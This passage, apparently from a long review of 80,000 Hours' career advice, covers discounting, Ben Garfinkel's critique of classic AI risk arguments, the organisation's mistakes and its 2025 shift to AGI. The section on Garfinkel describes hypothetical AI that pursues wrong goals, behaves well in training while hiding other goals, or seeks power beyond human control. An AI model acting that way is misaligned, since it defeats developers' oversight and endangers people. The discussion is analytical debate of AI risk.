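Medium-termism is hard to maintain, however, for anyone unsure of the discount rate. Suppose a medium-termist allows a 1 per cent chance that the right rate is only 0.001 per cent, and that civilisation could last long enough for this to matter. At that rate the future is worth 100,000 years of present value, so a 1 per cent chance of it adds 1,000 years to her estimate, forty times the original 25. If she averages discounted values as Weitzman did, she has to be very confident in her rate to avoid returning most of the way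 to longtermism.

Todd disliked the names of these views, because most near-termists agree that future generations matter. He thought they differed from longtermists mainly in method, putting more weight on things that seem good by common sense and less on speculative priorities. Koehler added that near-termists want feedback on whether their work is succeeding, which is hard to get if you are trying to affect the world a thousand years from now.

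This makes the choice of problems less secure than Todd's examples suggest. Someone who rejects longtermism because she discounts the future can still work on AI alignment if she thinks the danger is near. But if she rejects it because she distrusts speculative arguments, she has reason to drop alignment even if the danger is supposed to arrive within her lifetime. She would care more about the stronger evidence for malaria nets than about when the benefits arrive, and 80,000 Hours would have to change most of its list if it shared her doubts.

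### Garfinkel's criticisms of the case for AI

The episode only briefly discusses whether AI safety deserved to be a priority. Koehler said that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had recently given reasons on the podcast to think the problem was somewhat less pressing than some people had thought, but that he still considered it a big deal. Todd said it was still one of the most interesting areas to focus on, and they ended the conversation there.

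Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) had published that interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, on 9 July, about a year after Garfinkel recorded it. He had already argued for measured scepticism in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a 2018 conference in London. He questioned an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most fully in *Superintelligence*. The argument is roughly that somebody would build an AI that quickly became far more capable than anyone else. Its designers would fail to specify human preferences correctly because they are so intricate, so the AI would pursue the wrong goals and nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

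80,000 Hours (2020) acknowledged in its notes to the interview that arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars of spending and many career changes. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for that much influence. Apart from Bostrom's work and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, there was very little writing on how an AI accident could end in existential catastrophe, and very few sceptical experts had answered the arguments point by point. He also thought the arguments relied on vague concepts such as "general intelligence" and "optimisation power", and on toy thought experiments that may be weak evidence about real systems.

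He also doubted that a single system would make a massive jump in ability. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. He didn't accept that goals must be very hard to convey to a machine just because nobody can write them down. Engineers can't write down exactly how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, but they have trained machines to do both.

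In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on the effective altruism forum, Garfinkel illustrated this last point with a cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for reducing dust, they will notice that this is a bad idea long before the robot can take over the world, and probably before it can use a door handle, because its goals and abilities develop together in training. A catastrophe would require promising training methods to produce murderous systems anyway, and developers to miss the signs until they had built one. Garfinkel was sceptical that either would happen.

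Another participant in the thread thought the best remaining case for worry came from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people pursue many other goals. Training might likewise produce an AI with goals other than the ones its developers rewarded. This is a serious problem for Garfinkel's reply, because the developers would never get the early warning he was counting on if such an AI behaved well throughout training. He agreed there was something to the intuition that systems more powerful than people could have subtly wrong goals, but he wasn't sure anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument.

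In the thread, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Ord's figure in *The Precipice* was about 10 per cent, 10 to 100 times higher. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarises a 2021 report in which Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy broke the argument for this risk into steps and gave each a probability. He multiplied them to get a risk of roughly 5 per cent by 2070, and a year later raised this to more than 10 per cent.

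Garfinkel thought even his lower figure was more than enough to justify a lot of work. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of everyone dying amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. He told Lempel that there were no sure ways to improve the long-term future, so a neglected problem with some plausible ways to help still compared well with most others.

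Garfinkel's doubts matter more for which AI careers to recommend. He argued that the more gradual progress is, the more important political instability and lasting bad outcomes become relative to accidents. He also thought that improving the future is probably more important than avoiding extinction, leaving aside how easy each is to influence. That view is close to the least popular of Todd's four kinds of longtermism. Garfinkel's views could favour careers in AI governance over technical safety, though he thought safety was probably easier to make progress on.

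Garfinkel remembered longtermists debating, a few years earlier, whether to encourage doctorates in machine learning at all, since AI might arrive before the students graduated. He warned that he might be exaggerating, and another participant remembered it differently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. Garfinkel believed that most established safety researchers had since moved on from the classic arguments, which still influenced the career choices of people outside the field. Those people included the readers of 80,000 Hours, and Todd and Koehler didn't discuss which version of the argument these readers had been acting on.

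### What Todd and Koehler left out

Todd and Koehler also cited no evidence about how their readers' careers had turned out. 80,000 Hours had been recording changes to readers' career plans for years, and could have checked whether people who specialised early were doing better than those who hadn't. Todd and Koehler did not mention the finding, published that April, that the organisation had overestimated its role in many of those changes.

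Wiblin introduced the episode by asking listeners to say in the annual survey how 80,000 Hours had "helped or hurt" them, but Todd and Koehler didn't discuss anyone it had hurt. In Todd's example of poor fit, the reader still becomes an above-average economist. He didn't consider someone who aims at a recommended job and fails to get one.

Denise Melchin describes something like this in *My mistakes on the path to impact*. She had made doing good a major priority for several years, and concluded that her mistakes had left her on a less promising path than she once expected. According to *Illustrated summary My mistakes on the path to impact*, she applied for only about seven jobs, all at effective altruism organisations, after her degree and a summer internship. Almost three years passed between her graduation and her first "real job", and she was confused about why she did so well in some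 settings and got nowhere in others. The discussion group EA Anywhere chose her post for an event as an important example of how the movement's advice affects real decisions and harms motivation and wellbeing.

Melchin warned that her analysis was probably at least a bit misguided, and one person's story doesn't show how common such cases were or how far 80,000 Hours was responsible for them. Wiblin asked about negative effects as well as positive ones in his survey, and he said the staff would read the answers for their next annual review.

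## What 80,000 Hours changed between late 2020 and 2026

In its November 2020 review, two months after the conversation, 80,000 Hours admitted that between about 2017 and 2019 it had given its most engaged readers the mistaken impression that it cared about very little besides AI safety. One forum post from November 2019 described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

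Brenton Mayer, a staff member, had looked into this with an informal poll early in 2020. He asked several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community what they thought the organisation's views were, then asked the staff for their own. The community members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other longtermist work, than the staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community's labour to go into AI as the staff did. The poll was small and covered only close followers of the organisation, so it is little evidence of what casual readers believed.

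The staff's remedies included the podcast interview in which Garfinkel criticised the case for working on AI, and the longer lists of careers and problems, though they had already been considering several of these steps. They decided against the obvious remedy of a blog post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had once made a much stronger impression than they intended, and because AI safety was still their top priority.

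In a July 2022 note, they said their recent content had probably erred the other way, making AI seem less important than they thought it was. They may have overcorrected, or they may have become more worried about AI faster than their writing showed. A second poll would have helped to show which, but they didn't report one.

### FTX, biology and the 2023 guide

Todd's worries in 2020 were mostly about readers doing less good than they could, while the review for 2021 and 2022 dealt with harm. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give, and had interviewed him on its podcast. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors later indicted him. The staff wrote that they deeply regretted featuring him so prominently. They removed most references to him, kept the interview page online with notes about the collapse,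 and changed how they vet stories like his.

In the other case, an adviser on a one-to-one call some time before 2019 was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research. The person who got this advice published research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help others develop dangerous technologies. When Todd and Koehler compared specialists with generalists, they asked only how much good each would do, and didn't consider that work done to build career capital could itself be dangerous.

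In the same review, the staff admitted that they had put off deciding what counts as an official view of 80,000 Hours and what is only an author's opinion. The question had become more important as the organisation grew and its staff disagreed more.

Todd stepped down in 2022 after ten years in charge, as 80,000 Hours told podcast listeners. His successor, Howie Lempel, left to run the parent charity after FTX collapsed, and Mayer stood in until Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024. Koehler later wrote that these changes made hiring harder, and that the staff thought they had probably been wrong not to grow sooner.

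80,000 Hours published the second edition of its career guide in 2023, eight years after the first. In its next review, it reported that it had substantially changed its recommendations on career capital and improved its advice on personal fit and on exploring different careers. The new guide also has more on avoiding harm, and uses Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale when discussing earning to give. Todd had worried about these subjects, but the staff didn't explain in their summary which way the advice on career capital had moved, or why. They reported about three times as many newsletter sign-ups in the first month as in the month before, which is good evidence that people read the guide but not that it improved their choices.

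### The decision to concentrate on AGI

In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on 20 March, Bowerman (2025) announced the organisation's largest change since Todd's conversation with Koehler. It would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but had never cut back other work this far to make room for it.

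Bowerman thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms on AI were still forming, so people still had time to influence them. 80,000 Hours could help more people do so, but it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover even AI safety well.

Part of the evidence for 2030 came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In the discussion under 80,000 Hours' announcement, a staff member noted that the site's forecast for AGI had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030. One reader objected that an AI could meet the site's criteria without being able to replace a human worker. It would have to pass some tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person, but it wouldn't need to work on a task for days or learn a new job as fast as a human.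 Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

The organisation planned to do little or no research into careers outside AI, and to do less to build the effective altruism community. In 2020 Todd had listed movement building as a priority for patient longtermists, so that group lost some support too. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and vacancies unrelated to AI would have to meet a higher bar to appear on the job board. In 2024, 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes had focused on AI. The team now expected about 80 per cent to do so over the next two years. At the same rate of release, that would leave about 8 episodes a year for everything else, down from 26.

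Work on other dangers could still qualify if it made AI go better. Pandemic preparedness qualified, for example, because AI might help people design biological weapons. Bowerman also wrote that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

### What the critics wanted instead

Many critics on the forum agreed that AI was very important. One of them, Rocky, wanted 80,000 Hours to keep advising on many problems under its own name and to launch the AI work under a different one. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years refining its advice and earning trust, and Rocky doubted that newer organisations could replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that even if AGI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now.

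The staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But the existing site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was, and Koehler pointed out that a new one would need time to find an audience. They said they would keep the career guide and were glad that other advisers existed, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

Another commenter argued that somebody should give career advice across all problems, and that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate. A second replied that somebody should also give excellent advice on AI careers right away, and that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate for that too. If both are right, the choice depends on which job someone else could take over sooner. 80,000 Hours already had staff who knew the AI field, so there was a good case for having them work on AI career advice. The case for giving up its broad public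 image was much weaker, because strangers take years to trust an adviser.

Another commenter, Romain, had discovered effective altruism while looking for general advice on doing good with his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI. But he later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in the previous year he had given the largest share of his donations to AI. Koehler told him the organisation planned to keep presenting itself as an adviser on careers that do good, whatever the problem, but to make its focus on AI much clearer. In September 2026, the menu above 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems.

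It is unclear whether the new focus has driven away people like Romain. By mid-2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos, one of which had over five million views. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, visits to the website fell later that year, mainly because the staff had cut back on marketing. Neither figure separates people who came for general advice from those who came for AI. Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring slightly fewer people into effective altruism than it otherwise would have.

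University groups were already losing confidence in 80,000 Hours. An organiser at the University of Chicago said their group would probably stop sending newcomers there for advice, because newcomers hadn't yet chosen a problem to work on. A commenter on that exchange thought the new arrangement was at least more honest, since it no longer gave a false appearance of openness.

A critic who worked full time on AI objected on moral grounds that ranking existential risk first seems to require longtermism or something like it, so an organisation at the centre of a broad movement shouldn't commit itself entirely to that view. Koehler replied that the risks from AI were high enough to come first without any extreme view, though this might require some concern for future people. Todd had worried about the same thing in 2020, but was partly reassured that several problems on the list would still belong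 there if longtermism were wrong. After March 2025, that reassurance depended much more on AI alone.

Geoffrey Miller thought the change didn't go far enough. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well, so he wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign against building it. He also thought the organisation had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but she thought it less likely that everyone could be persuaded to stop building it. By 2026 some of her colleagues sounded more hopeful about political action. Todd recommended building public support for a possible pause, and Wiblin (2026) argued in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority.

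### The missing signs of failure

Bowerman had called the decision a bet that might not pay off. He promised that the staff would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the course of AI or their own effectiveness. A forum user asked them to go further and commit to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030.

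80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published either the signs or such a commitment. The staff may have a private list of signs, but they gave none in their review of 2023 to mid-2025 or in the half-year update that followed. 80,000 Hours wrote in its May 2026 strategy statement that its activities would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. Readers can't check whether that condition has been met, because it depends entirely on what the staff believe.

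A forecast-based threshold for reversing the change would probably not have been met so far, since Bowerman's "plausible by 2030" looks cautious beside the forecasts Todd described in May 2026. Todd told Qureshi, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' own podcast, that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic saw a 60 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Todd thought many researchers inside the leading companies agreed, and he had heard similar views from people at DeepMind and OpenAI.

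But faster progress supports only the first part of the bet. The rest depends on whether the narrower strategy moves more people into useful work than the old one did, and soon enough to matter. 80,000 Hours had once overestimated its effect on careers by a factor of about two, so it had good reason to publish criteria for success in advance.

It is also unclear how 80,000 Hours would notice that another problem had become more pressing than AI. Koehler rejected a critic's charge that the organisation considered its analysis finished, citing the several weeks Bowerman had recently spent comparing priorities within AI, such as preventing coups, protecting digital minds and avoiding misaligned systems. That is serious work, but all of it takes the focus on AI as given. When the staff reordered their list of the world's most pressing problems in 2025, they followed the views of researchers who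 study global catastrophic risks. Those researchers are a sensible choice for comparing catastrophes, but they probably wouldn't be the first to notice that something else matters more.

In the May 2026 statement, the staff are also more specific about the dangers they have in mind, naming AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. In Todd's 2020 terms, this is urgent and targeted longtermism. A small group could control the future without humanity going extinct, so the second danger is close to the kind of trajectory change that Todd thought was the least popular focus in 2020.

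### Todd's advice in 2026

Penguin Random House published Todd's rewritten career guide in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he said people choosing between jobs should compare their impact, the career capital they build, personal fit, anything else that matters for satisfaction and personal goals, and what each job would teach them about which careers suit them.

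Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within about one to four years, then make perhaps five years' worth of progress in a year or less. In the middle one, automation comes in the early 2030s and the acceleration takes longer because it depends on building many more chips. In the slowest, progress from current methods stalls until someone finds a new approach or can afford much more computing power. He thought this increasingly unlikely. He told Qureshi that some forecasters with excellent records had shocked him by putting the chance of automation beginning in 2026 at about 10 per cent.

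Todd now gives career capital and exploration a bit less weight than before, because people have less time to use what they gain. He measures that time by when a person can have the most impact, rather than by the date of AGI. That point may come just before AGI or, if change is slower, 10 or 15 years after it. A new graduate may need to aim for a later date than a senior official who already has influence. He suggests that everyone plan over at least 5 or 10 years. In 2020 he said that even an urgent longtermist could reasonably start a PhD if the decisive moment was coming in 2090.

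To show that training is still worthwhile, he used the example of someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive. He said she would recoup the year in roughly four or five years, so even a five-year horizon would justify it. This is slightly too generous. If she does nothing useful while training and then works at 1 + *g* times her old rate, she breaks even over a total of *T* years when

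(1 + *g*) × (*T* − 1) = *T*, so *T* = (1 + *g*)/*g*.

For a gain of 20 per cent, *T* is six years. Over five years she does 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, slightly less than the five she would have done without training. For a gain of 50 per cent, *T* falls to three years, and if she doubles her output it is two. Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20 per cent, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. His advice therefore still holds over a short horizon for people who can expect a large gain, but a long degree that adds only a little has become much harder to justify.

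Todd also thinks AI needs a wider range of people than it once did. Organisations in the field told 80,000 Hours that they were short of managers, recruiters and accountants, and he said that people without a background in AI could often move into these jobs, communications or policy within a few months. This makes transferable career capital more attractive than it was in 2020. In the first invented example of whether to specialise, specialising was better if today's top problem had more than a 56 per cent chance of staying on top. That threshold rises to 71 per cent if demand for general skills raises the good a generalist does on that problem from 6 units a year to 8.

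Automation gives people another reason to stay adaptable. Todd recommends skills that are hard for AI to replace or that become more valuable alongside it, such as managing people and making decisions in messy situations. He expects the best choices to keep changing, so he advises people to follow what is valuable at the time rather than look for a permanent solution.

### The end of the mistakes page

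In April 2026, 80,000 Hours still told visitors to its mistakes page that it might add new entries. By August it had posted a notice that it no longer maintained the page, which it had last updated in early 2023. The staff wrote that they continued to learn from their mistakes internally, and that their organisational reviews were now the best public source of their thinking.

Those reviews are a poor replacement. The staff considered not publishing one for 2023 to mid-2025 because they weren't raising money at the time. They eventually published a minimal version without "opinionated reflections" and warned that it was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. The 2019 review included arguments against funding 80,000 Hours.

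The staff still admit failures in public. They reported that they had spent $4.8 million on advertising and sponsorship over two and a half years, that each promising user had cost more to attract than they wanted, and that they would cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million. In the half-year update, they said they had missed a target for clicks on job advertisements. They knew of about 181 new placements made through the job board, but employers were getting more weak applicants from it than in 2024. These admissions concern how well 80,000 Hours reaches people and fills jobs, whereas the old entries on career capital and biology concerned its advice.
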